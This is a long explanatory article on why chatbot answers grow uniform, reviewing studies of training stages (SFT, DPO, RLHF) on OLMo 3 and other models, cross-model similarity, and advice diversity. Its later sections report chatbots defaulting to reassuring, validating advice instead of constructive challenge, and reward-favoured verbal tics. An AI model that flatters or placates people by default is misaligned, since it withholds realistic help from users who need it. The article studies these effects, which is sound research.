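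Max Spero of Pangram, which makes a detector for AI writing, told WIRED that developers have no way to tell a model that something is good writing once but not the tenth time. A reward model, like a rater who judges one answer at a time, gives scores that don't account for how often users have already read a comforting sentence in other conversations.

### Phrases nobody has audited

OpenAI's audit gives strong evidence that one reward favoured creature words and reasonable evidence that the habit spread from there, but it doesn't estimate how many other tics began in a similar way. OpenAI looked for goblins because a researcher happened to notice them, and a goblin is easy to notice in an answer about software. A closing like "Whatever you enjoy most" attracts less attention because people write it too. Finding the source of the goblins doesn't make any particular explanation for that closing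 more likely.

There is even less evidence that phrases have spread from one company's chatbot to another's. In a September 2026 discussion that Wu and colleagues reviewed, users blamed the odd expressions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Wu and colleagues call this explanation speculative. A shared phrase isn't enough to show that one chatbot learned from the other, because both may have learned from the same text or their developers may have rewarded the same tone.

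A developer who found the source of the neutral closing would also have more trouble removing it than removing mentions of goblins. The developer could delete most training examples that mention goblins without losing much, but deleting every answer that tells users to follow their own taste would also remove those where that was the right advice.

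## Which stage of training removes the variety

OpenAI's audit and the search through OLMo 3's training data each traced a few words to a source. To find out which stage of training removes variety, researchers save a copy of the model after each stage (a checkpoint), ask every checkpoint the same questions many times, and measure how much its answers differ. Early evidence suggested that RLHF was responsible. Later studies also tested the base model and found that SFT can remove more variety than preference tuning, depending on whose answers the model learns to imitate.

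### How to measure variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, score each set of answers in four ways.

The measure of wording counts distinct word sequences. "Assam is strong" and "Assam is cheap" together contain four two-word sequences, but "Assam is" occurs twice, so only three are distinct and the score is 3/4. Longer texts inevitably repeat more sequences, so researchers divide by the number of distinct sequences that random draws would produce, instead of by the total.

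> wording diversity = U / (V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^T))

U is the number of distinct sequences, T is the total number of sequences, and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The final score is an average over sequences of one to five tokens.

An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is close to 1 for equivalent texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Diversity of meaning is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers. Suppose two answers recommend Assam in different words and have a similarity of 0.9, while a third recommends sencha and has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the others. The average similarity is 0.5, so the diversity is 0.5.

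"Milk improves Assam" and "Milk ruins Assam" could look like near-duplicates on both measures, although they contradict each other. A third measure therefore uses a classifier to estimate the probability that one statement implies or contradicts another.

> stance diversity = 1 − average of (probability of implication − probability of contradiction)

If the classifier gives the two sentences about milk a 5% chance of implication and a 90% chance of contradiction, the score is 1.85. Answers that imply each other score near 0 and unrelated answers score near 1. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreements.

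The Vendi score converts the similarities in meaning into an effective number of different answers. If 8 of 16 answers recommend Assam and 8 recommend sencha, the score is 2, assuming the answers within each group mean exactly the same thing and the two groups have nothing in common. If 14 recommend Assam and 2 recommend sencha, the score is about 1.5. In this simple case, the score is e raised to the entropy of the two groups' shares. With real answers, the eigenvalues of the table of similarities replace the shares.

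None of these measures would reliably detect a stock closing. If 16 answers of 200 words each ended with the same ten-word sentence, that sentence would make up 5% of the text, and the answers could still score highly for variety of wording. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* describes a similar problem in fiction. Researchers had judged methods meant to preserve diversity by wording and embeddings, but models trained with those methods still repeated the same emotional arcs and types of opening.

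The variety a study finds also depends on which answers it compares. Most studies compare answers to the same question rather than to different ones, so they can't show whether a closing recurs across topics.

### The first comparison of SFT and RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and about 64,000 human comparisons to train the reward model. They then applied RLHF with PPO and a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.05.

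They also tested best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This method uses the same reward model as RLHF but doesn't train the chatbot any further, so it helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of reinforcement learning.

They measured diversity within a prompt by taking 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, scoring each set of 16 and averaging the results. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the SFT model's in wording and meaning. They measured diversity across prompts by taking one summary of each post and scoring all of them as a single set. The RLHF model was again less varied, but the gap was much smaller. The two models showed no meaningful difference on the stance measure in either comparison. A second family of models, in five sizes, showed the same trends.

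Kirk and colleagues describe their result across prompts as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers to different inputs more alike. Stock closings are an example of this kind of sameness, so it matters that the measured effect was small. Summaries chosen by best-of-16 were at least as varied across prompts in wording and meaning as the SFT model's, so using the reward model can't explain the loss by itself. But best-of-16 is also gentler, since it can make a given summary at most 16 times as probable, while RLHF has no such fixed limit.

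RLHF reduced variety but improved quality. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the SFT model's, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which neither model had trained on. In a second experiment, on instruction following, the RLHF model's advantage held up especially well when the test instructions had several steps and differed most from the training data. On easier tests, the RLHF model's quality dropped about as much as the SFT model's on unfamiliar inputs, or slightly more, but it still performed better overall.

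In initial experiments on instruction-following models, which are closer to a chatbot, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that their measures suited short texts better, and that the longer answers of RLHF models complicated the comparison. Another reason may be that the SFT model had learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, which had itself been through RLHF. If RLHF had narrowed those answers, the SFT model could have learned that narrowness by imitating them, leaving less variety for its own RLHF stage to remove.

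When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, diversity among responses to the same prompt went down. Under the amplification formula, a stronger penalty should preserve more variety. Their models may have finished training some way from the optimum that the formula describes.

### Following one model through every stage

Kirk and colleagues began their comparison with the SFT model, so they couldn't measure how much variety SFT had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues began with the base model. They studied 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, all trained from the same base model by three routes.

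- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. For SFT, they imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- The Instruct models answer directly. For SFT, they imitated about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning followed.
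- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Each checkpoint generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from programming and school mathematics to stories and conversations about contested values. For the Think models, the researchers deleted the reasoning before scoring the answers. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity in meaning each stage removed or restored, in percentage points averaged over the 15 tasks.

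| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both the Think and the Instruct models, SFT removed more variety than DPO. DPO removed little from the Think models, partly because little remained after SFT. But it also removed a smaller share of what remained, about a tenth compared with more than a third in the Instruct models. By the end of training, the two kinds of model had nearly the same variety. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to about 1.8.

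Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data largely determine when a model loses its variety, while how much remains at the end depends on the training method. They also point out that not every loss is bad, since some of the answers that disappeared were wrong.

### Why the Instruct figure is hard to interpret

The Instruct models' SFT increased diversity, although the table shows a 38% loss relative to the base model. This training started from the Think model after its own SFT, when 62% of the base model's diversity had already gone, and it recovered 24 points. The 38% therefore isn't simply the effect of imitating varied sources instead of two teachers.

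The researchers did not train the base model separately on each dataset, so we don't know how much variety the Instruct data alone would have removed. They acknowledge that some of the recovery may have come from retraining a narrowed model on any new data. The datasets also differ in more than the number of sources, because the Instruct data include function calls and leave out the reasoning. The two sets of DPO pairs differ as well.

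How the Instruct models' diversity changes during training also varies a great deal by task. The table shows their diversity in meaning for five of the 15 tasks, including at the stage they inherited from the Think models.

| Task | Base model | Think SFT | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Final Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |
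| Stories | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Conversations about values | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Requests from real users | 0.335 | 0.160 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.118 |

For news summaries and misconceptions, the Instruct data restored most of the variety, and DPO then removed more than half of it. For the other three tasks, which are the closest to a question about which tea to drink, most of the variety never came back, so DPO had less to remove. After Instruct SFT, these tasks had lost 49% to 65% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed only another 2 to 11 percentage points.

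The 62% and 38% losses happened during SFT, but the preference tuning of other models may have caused part of them. The SFT data came largely from finished chatbots, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. A model that imitates a narrow chatbot becomes narrow too, even if it isn't trained on human comparisons itself. SFT on answers written by many different people might produce quite different results.

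### The same meaning in more words

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced diversity in both wording and meaning. In OLMo 3, the two often moved in opposite directions. On story prompts, diversity in wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while diversity in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In conversations about values, diversity in wording roughly tripled while diversity in meaning fell. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied words to express much the same content.

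The exceptions are XSum, one of the news summary tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where wording diversity also fell. The base model's low scores may also overstate how similar its answers are to each other, because the measure pools all 16 answers to a prompt. A model that repeats itself within a story scores as badly as one that tells the same story 16 times.

A chatbot's wording can become more varied even while users complain that it always sounds the same, because the score covers thousands of words and a verbal tic involves only a few. Karouzos and colleagues compared only answers to the same prompt, so their results don't show whether the models repeated phrases from one prompt to the next.

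### Reinforcement learning without preferences

The RL-Zero models, which trained without a KL penalty, kept 93% of the base model's diversity, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to remove much variety. The narrowness of the reward seemed to matter. The model trained to follow formatting instructions kept 99%, while the first of the models trained on code kept 88%.

The RL-Zero models also learned less, solving between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. On stories, for which they had received no reward, they did no better than the base model in comparisons judged by a language model, so it isn't surprising that their stories stayed as varied as before. The experiment also provides little evidence about RLHF, because a reward model fitted to people's preferences scores the style of every answer, while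 most of an answer's style has no effect on the score from a program that checks arithmetic.

### Does writing out the reasoning narrow the answers?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models gave similar answers because reasoning first led them to the same conclusion each time. They made the models answer without reasoning and report that variety didn't recover on any task. They conclude that the narrowing is stored in the model's weights, so changing the answer's format can't undo it.

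This holds for most tasks, but the paper's own detailed results contradict it for summaries. Without reasoning, the finished Think model's diversity in meaning doubled on Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, and more than doubled on news articles, from 0.091 to 0.220. Summary quality also fell steeply, so bad summaries may account for much of the added variety. In conversations about values, diversity rose only slightly, from 0.091 to 0.102.

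### One teacher or many

Two other papers offer more direct evidence that the source of the SFT data matters. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on twelve solutions to each problem, either all from one teacher or from twelve different teachers. After both versions went through reinforcement learning, the one with twelve teachers solved more of the problems when it had many attempts. Choosing solutions that took different routes also helped, even when they all came from one teacher.

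Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on text from several models instead of one helped preserve the breadth and diversity of the output.

These experiments vary the data on purpose, so they support the data explanation better than the comparison of Think and Instruct does. But the first experiment is about routes to a correct answer rather than phrasing. If all twelve teachers end their advice with the same sentence, the model might do so too, even if it solves problems in many ways.

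### Studies that blame preference tuning

Other researchers have found that variety disappears mainly after SFT. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories, and O'Mahony and colleagues traced the loss in creative tasks to the reward-based stage. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) followed a series of models trained under controlled conditions. It distinguishes how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token from how much its complete answers differ, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

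*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports the most striking figures, but they come from several experiments that are easy to confuse. Liu drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and sorted the answers into clusters. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 40% of the questions when Liu grouped them by shared two-word sequences, and for 79% when Liu used embeddings. Neither figure shows which stage of training made the answers alike.

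To separate the stages, Liu followed a smaller chain of models from Mistral to Zephyr, which was trained with SFT and then DPO. The share of questions with a single cluster was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO. Liu concludes that SFT preserves diversity and DPO causes the collapse. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report this conclusion alongside the 40 to 79% figure, which makes the effect of DPO look at least ten times as large as Liu measured.

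The count of single clusters is also a crude way to compare stages. Suppose a base model gives eight different answers to a question in ten attempts, the SFT model gives three and the DPO model gives one. SFT has removed most of the variety, but the count changes only at DPO. Liu's other measure, the average uncertainty about the next token, has no such threshold and still shows most of the loss at DPO. It fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, which is like choosing among 3.2, 2.9 and 2.2 equally likely tokens, respectively.

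In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found that the effective number of plausible next steps, which they call the branching factor, often falls as an answer goes on. If this is true of advice about tea, a chatbot has the fewest options in its last sentence, where the stock closing appears. But they measured predictability in general, not the repetition of any particular ending.

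The size of the effect varied more between models than between stages. Only 0.5% of questions had a single cluster in Tülu 3, although it had been through DPO and reinforcement learning. The figure was 28.5% for the finished version of Qwen3-14B and 1% for its base model. Liu treats the Qwen result as confirmation that alignment causes the collapse. The result does suggest that something done to the base model caused it, but comparing only those two versions can't show whether the cause was SFT, preference tuning or another change.

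Evidence from reasoning tasks points more to SFT. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared how often a model solves a problem on the first attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in several attempts. During SFT, first-attempt success rose, but success across several attempts soon fell because the model settled on one line of reasoning and one final answer. Reinforcement learning didn't reverse the fall.

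These findings need not conflict, because the stage that removes the variety can differ between models. OLMo 3 shows both patterns on the misconceptions that Liu used. Diversity fell from 0.353 in the base model to 0.119 after Think SFT, so imitation had removed most of it. After Instruct SFT it was still 0.327, and DPO then cut it to 0.158. A researcher would therefore have blamed SFT after seeing only the Think checkpoints, but DPO after seeing only the Instruct ones.

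### Chat templates

Chatbot software wraps each user message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the message ends and the assistant's answer should begin. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, found that these markers make a model's writing less varied. With a template, models produced story completions and free text that varied little, even at a high temperature, a setting that makes each choice of token more random. When the researchers then fine-tuned models with a range of prompt formats, keeping the same format in training and use mattered for mathematics problems and for following precise instructions, but made little difference on tests of knowledge.

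The researchers deliberately varied the format, so this is good evidence that the template has its own effect. But the template isn't necessarily a rival explanation to preference tuning, because the markers mean nothing to a model until training gives them a meaning. If every answer that raters rewarded came after the same marker, the marker could become a cue for the rewarded style. Zhao and colleagues found something similar with goblins, which spread furthest when the training prompt was close to the model's default persona.

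If a researcher prompts a base model with plain text and a chatbot with a chat template, some of the difference between their answers will come from the template rather than the weights. Comparisons between SFT and DPO checkpoints are safer, as long as both use the same template.

### The claim that alignment makes no difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that the typical style of chatbots doesn't depend on preference tuning. The paper covers 13 existing models and four small ones that Mahapatra trained to test a remedy. Each existing model wrote 1,000 texts on various topics. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headings, semicolons and "delve into", and divided each feature's frequency in these texts by its frequency in a large sample of human writing.

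Many features were far more common in the models' output than in the human text. On average, "in conclusion" appeared about 50 times as often and headings about 170 times as often, though most of the figure for headings comes from OLMo-1B-Instruct alone. But semicolons appeared only about 3% as often, and no model began a text with "Certainly" or "Absolutely", two supposed marks of chatbots.

To test the claim about alignment, Mahapatra compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows the average ratio to the human text over all 24 features.

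| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training doesn't make the style more pronounced. But the lack of a significant difference isn't evidence that there is none, and the average more than doubled in three of the four pairs. With only 24 features, a single extreme one can dominate the average and make the test too weak to detect a difference. In OLMo-1B-Instruct, headings were about 2,100 times as common as in the human text, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the average of 104.6.

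Juzek and Ward compared the same two versions of Llama 3.2 3B using a much larger vocabulary and found hundreds of significant differences, so Mahapatra's test may have had too little data. Mahapatra also reports that only the two Llama models had been through RLHF, so the other two pairs can't show what RLHF does.

The paper is more persuasive in showing that a phrase can appear before a model is preference-tuned. The highest rate of "delve into" in the study, about 178 times the human rate, came from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so preference tuning of that model can't have caused it. Mahapatra's explanation is that people ask chatbots to explain things, and explanatory writing contains more headings, lists and formal phrases than the average document. This context shift is a problem for any comparison between chatbot answers and general web text, and human answers to the same questions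 would be a fairer standard. But it can't easily explain why two versions of one model differ when they get the same prompts.

### Separating the raters from the training

Comparing a base model with its finished version can show that post-training changed the model, but not which stage did it. Comparing checkpoints can identify the stage, but can't separate the effect of its method from that of its data, since each stage introduces both. Only a few of these experiments change one factor at a time. The comparison of one teacher with twelve varies only the SFT data, and Yun and colleagues' fine-tuning varies only the template. Kirk and colleagues come close to isolating reinforcement learning, since best-of-16 and RLHF used the same reward model.

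None of these experiments isolates the effect of the raters' preferences. A researcher could do so by training one SFT model with DPO twice on the same pairs of answers, once with the raters' real choices and once with each winner chosen by coin toss. If both versions lost the same amount of variety, the raters' taste wouldn't be the cause. If only the first lost variety, it would be worth tracing which preference in the raters' choices was responsible. Besides measuring variety within each question, the researcher could count closings across answers to different questions to see whether "whichever one you enjoy most" was part of the narrowing.

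## How alike the opinions, advice and ideas in the answers are

If a user asks five chatbots which tea to drink and they all recommend Assam, the last four answers add little, even if each is worded differently. Counting repeated phrases would miss this similarity, so researchers have looked for it in metaphors, slogans, survey answers and advice about personal problems. Many of them tested only finished chatbots. Such tests can show that answers are alike, but attributing the similarity to preference tuning also requires testing a version of the same model that hasn't been through it.

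### Similar answers from different developers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 100 requests with no single right answer that real users had sent to a chatbot, such as writing a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. They gave each request to 25 models, 50 times per model, at settings that allow varied answers, and used an embedding model to measure how similar the answers were in meaning.

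The 50 answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos, which is less surprising because they share a developer.

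Jiang and colleagues found that finished models are alike, but they didn't compare models before and after preference tuning, so their results don't show whether tuning is the cause. They suggest that developers may share data sources or train on the output of each other's models, and they leave finding the cause to future work.

### Alike compared with what?

A similarity of 0.8 doesn't by itself show that two answers give the same advice. Answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a length, even if they disagree. "Drink Assam in the morning because it's strong" and "Drink sencha in the morning because it's light" recommend different teas but would probably score far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that the same study found for answers to unrelated requests. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the figure for unrelated answers a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

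Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline in the original data, using answers from 43 of the models. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as the metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. When a language model sorted the answers by idea, the median similarity of these pairs was 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. When a clustering algorithm sorted the answers instead, the median was 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8.

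Jiang and colleagues sampled answers with a method meant to increase variety, and 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The fairer comparison therefore still shows some convergence, but much less than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests.

Like the diversity measures used on training checkpoints, the embedding scores are a poor measure of verbal tics. Two answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models, so any habits a model has barely affect the scores.

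The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers and saw two groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label the comparisons in the answers from the 43 models, and found a river in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. They reject the two-group description because the weaver is only one of many rare alternatives. The answers are still very similar, and two drawn at random would both mention a river about 81% of the time.

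Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, including friendship, food and the internet. The answers about time were among the least varied, so time is an unusually strong example of similarity. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea still accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

People might choose the river just as often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Neither team has human answers to compare. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowdworkers, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim that there isn't one.

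Other researchers have compared models with people or with less heavily trained models. In their review of earlier work, Dierking and colleagues cite *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) and *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) as evidence that post-training concentrates a model on a single perspective. The second paper's subtitle attributes a loss of "conceptual diversity" to alignment. Dierking and colleagues also list *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for humanlike diversity, among studies in which post-training made answers less varied. Their summary doesn't single out preference tuning.

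### Scores for equally good answers

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models might contribute to the sameness. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 human choices for each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better, as expected for requests without a right answer.

The researchers then compared the average human ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched the ratings less well among answers that people had rated about equally good, and where the raters disagreed most. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that reward models favour one of several equally good answers, and that a chatbot trained on those scores will overvalue it. Under the amplification formula, even a small unwarranted difference in scores could lead a chatbot to overvalue an answer.

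The drop in correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. When people rate answers almost equally, the remaining differences in their ratings are mostly noise, so even a good reward model would match them poorly. The size of the gaps between the reward model's scores for these answers would be more informative, because training amplifies those gaps. Jiang and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot on the scores.

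### Reassurance as the default advice

The closest evidence on recommendations comes from *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026). They gave 1,280 personal situations, posted on Reddit forums about subjects such as marriage, debt, depression and legal trouble, to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They compared the models' answers with the top-rated comment on each post.

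They classified every reply by whether it comforted or challenged the person and whether it helped the person see their situation realistically and make their own choice. This gives five approaches, which they call personas.

- A Healer offers support and engages with the person's choices. Neutral replies that do so also count.
- A Stoic challenges the person and gives them something to work with.
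- A Technician gives neutral, practical help.
- An Enabler mostly placates or validates without giving insight.
- A Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward.

The table shows the percentage of replies that each of three language models classed as Healer. The figure in brackets is the effective number of personas, which is 1 if every reply has the same persona and 5 if all five are equally common.

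| Judge | Human replies | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 46.2 (3.87) | 99.8 (1.01) | 95.5 (1.24) | 91.3 (1.45) |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 13.8 (4.65) | 78.8 (2.10) | 63.4 (2.82) | 55.4 (3.10) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.5 (4.37) | 92.0 (1.42) | 75.3 (2.34) | 65.4 (2.78) |

All three judges rated the models as more reassuring and less varied than people, but the size of the difference depended on the judge. GPT-5.4-nano classified practically all of GPT-5.1's replies as taking the same approach, while Gemma classified about a fifth of them as taking a different one. None of the judges is clearly authoritative. GPT-5.4-nano matched one author's labels 73% of the time on comfort but only 47% on realism and choice, though it was usually within one step on that five-point scale.

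The human replies also had an advantage in variety because they came from many different people, while each model wrote all 1,280 of its own. One person who answered every post might have been much more consistent. But the human variation didn't come only from who replied, because people's approach also varied with the kind of post. By GPT-5.4-nano's count, 26% of human replies about domestic violence took an approach other than Healer, compared with 93% of replies to people who had asked whether they were in the wrong and been told that they were. On that second group of posts, Gemini departed from the Healer approach 26% of the time, the highest rate for any model in any context.

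Kumar and colleagues measured the approach each reply took, not what it recommended, so two Healer replies to someone in an unhappy marriage could give opposite advice. The researchers also didn't count how many replies avoided a recommendation by telling the person to follow their own feelings.

### Where the reassurance enters

The comparison with people used finished models, so Kumar and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after each stage of training, on 1,652 situations from Reddit, Stack Exchange, and counselling and career sites. The table shows the percentage of Healer replies, again with the effective number of personas in brackets.

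| Judge | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.9 (3.73) | 70.2 (2.35) | 78.2 (2.10) | 74.0 (2.33) |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 4.4 (2.48) | 27.0 (2.81) | 43.0 (2.99) | 37.2 (3.01) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.5 (2.72) | 24.8 (2.79) | 46.4 (3.01) | 40.3 (3.05) |

Every judge classified more replies as Healer after SFT, and still more after DPO. The increase was larger at SFT according to GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma, but slightly larger at DPO according to Qwen. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced the share a little.

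The judge models gave different results on whether training narrowed the range of the model's replies. Only GPT-5.4-nano's classifications showed less variety at the end of training than at the start. Gemma and Qwen had classed most of the base model's replies as Enabler, so the mix became more even when training turned some of those into Healer replies. By their classifications, the base model's advice already lacked variety, and training made it more reassuring without narrowing it.

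The rise after DPO is the study's best evidence that preference tuning affects the content of advice. Comparing answers from before and after DPO is also cleaner than comparing them with the base model's, because the base model received its questions in a different format. But Kumar and colleagues say that, like other checkpoint comparisons, the DPO comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

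More variety alone didn't make the advice better. When the researchers trained the final model to imitate the human replies, its range of approaches widened to the human level. But in a blinded test, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the imitating versions above the original model only about a quarter of the time. Many replies that were meant to challenge came across as cynical.

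The original model could challenge people constructively but seldom did. The researchers sampled its replies to 77 situations where the human reply had challenged the poster, and estimated that at least one of six replies would offer a constructive challenge 7.9% of the time. In situations that called for support, at least one of six replies offered it 97.2% of the time. Telling the model which approach the human had taken raised the figure for challenges to 21.7%.

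Some of the missing information also seemed to be present inside the model. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. The classifier identified 75% of the situations that called for a challenge, while the model's replies challenged the person in 5% of them. But over all three types of target, a classifier that used only the embeddings of the input did almost as well. Much of the signal may therefore lie in the words of the post, so the result doesn't prove that the model had worked out what the person needed.

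### Describing opinions without reproducing them

A chatbot that always recommends Assam may still be able to report that many people prefer green tea. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies this gap because some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, which works only if the models' repeated answers vary as people's answers do.

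When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 separate conversations. When the proportions were reversed, it answered B every time. It used the proportions to pick a single best answer instead of varying its answers. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of conversations, much as text-davinci-002 had favoured 97.

Jang and colleagues measure such failures by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. If a model should recommend Assam 70% of the time and sencha 30%, but always recommends Assam, the distance is 0.30. Across five targets, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52. When GPT-4o had to write down the proportions instead of following them, the distance fell to 0.03.

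That contrast overstates the model's knowledge, because the prompt had stated the proportions and the model could copy them. Real opinion surveys are a better test. The team took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people, described by characteristics such as age, income and party. The average distance from the real results was 0.46. When GPT-4o instead estimated the spread of public opinion in a single answer, the distance was 0.22, which was much closer but still far from perfect.

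The imaginary respondents were also very predictable. In a smaller set of questions and personas, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 attempts. A real person might also answer consistently, but the consistency is a fault if it gives everyone who fits a short description the same opinion, because real people of the same age, income and party disagree.

To test whether training caused the problem, Jang and colleagues gave explicit proportions to three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The base models had average distances of 0.19 to 0.20, while the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B had distances of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. Mistral's published description mentions SFT but no RLHF, so RLHF can't be the only cause. The base models weren't reliable either, and all of them failed on the two more complicated targets.

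In OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, the distance rose at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DPO worsened it about as much as SFT did. Extra training in itself doesn't seem to be responsible, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, but not to follow instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model.

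Another test rules out the chat template as the whole explanation. Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned successor, then added varying amounts of the difference to the base model while keeping the prompt the same. The more they added, the worse the model followed the proportions. With the Qwen2.5 models, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 1.25 times the difference.

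*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models playing characters with several specified traits. Its measure of how much the characters' behaviour converges was roughly 35% for the base version of Qwen-72B and 59% for the instruction-tuned version. The paper attributes the increase to alignment, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

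### Training on one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues also tested whether users can override a narrow default. They reused the questions about everyday decisions from their measurement of amplification. One question was whether to defend your view in a disagreement with a team leader or defer to the leader's experience. Each training run favoured one side.

This set-up was deliberately one-sided, so the researchers knew exactly what they had trained the models to favour. It did not test deployed chatbots, whose training combines many aims. The researchers used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

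With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after seeing only a small part of the training data. The preference carried over to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. It also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse.

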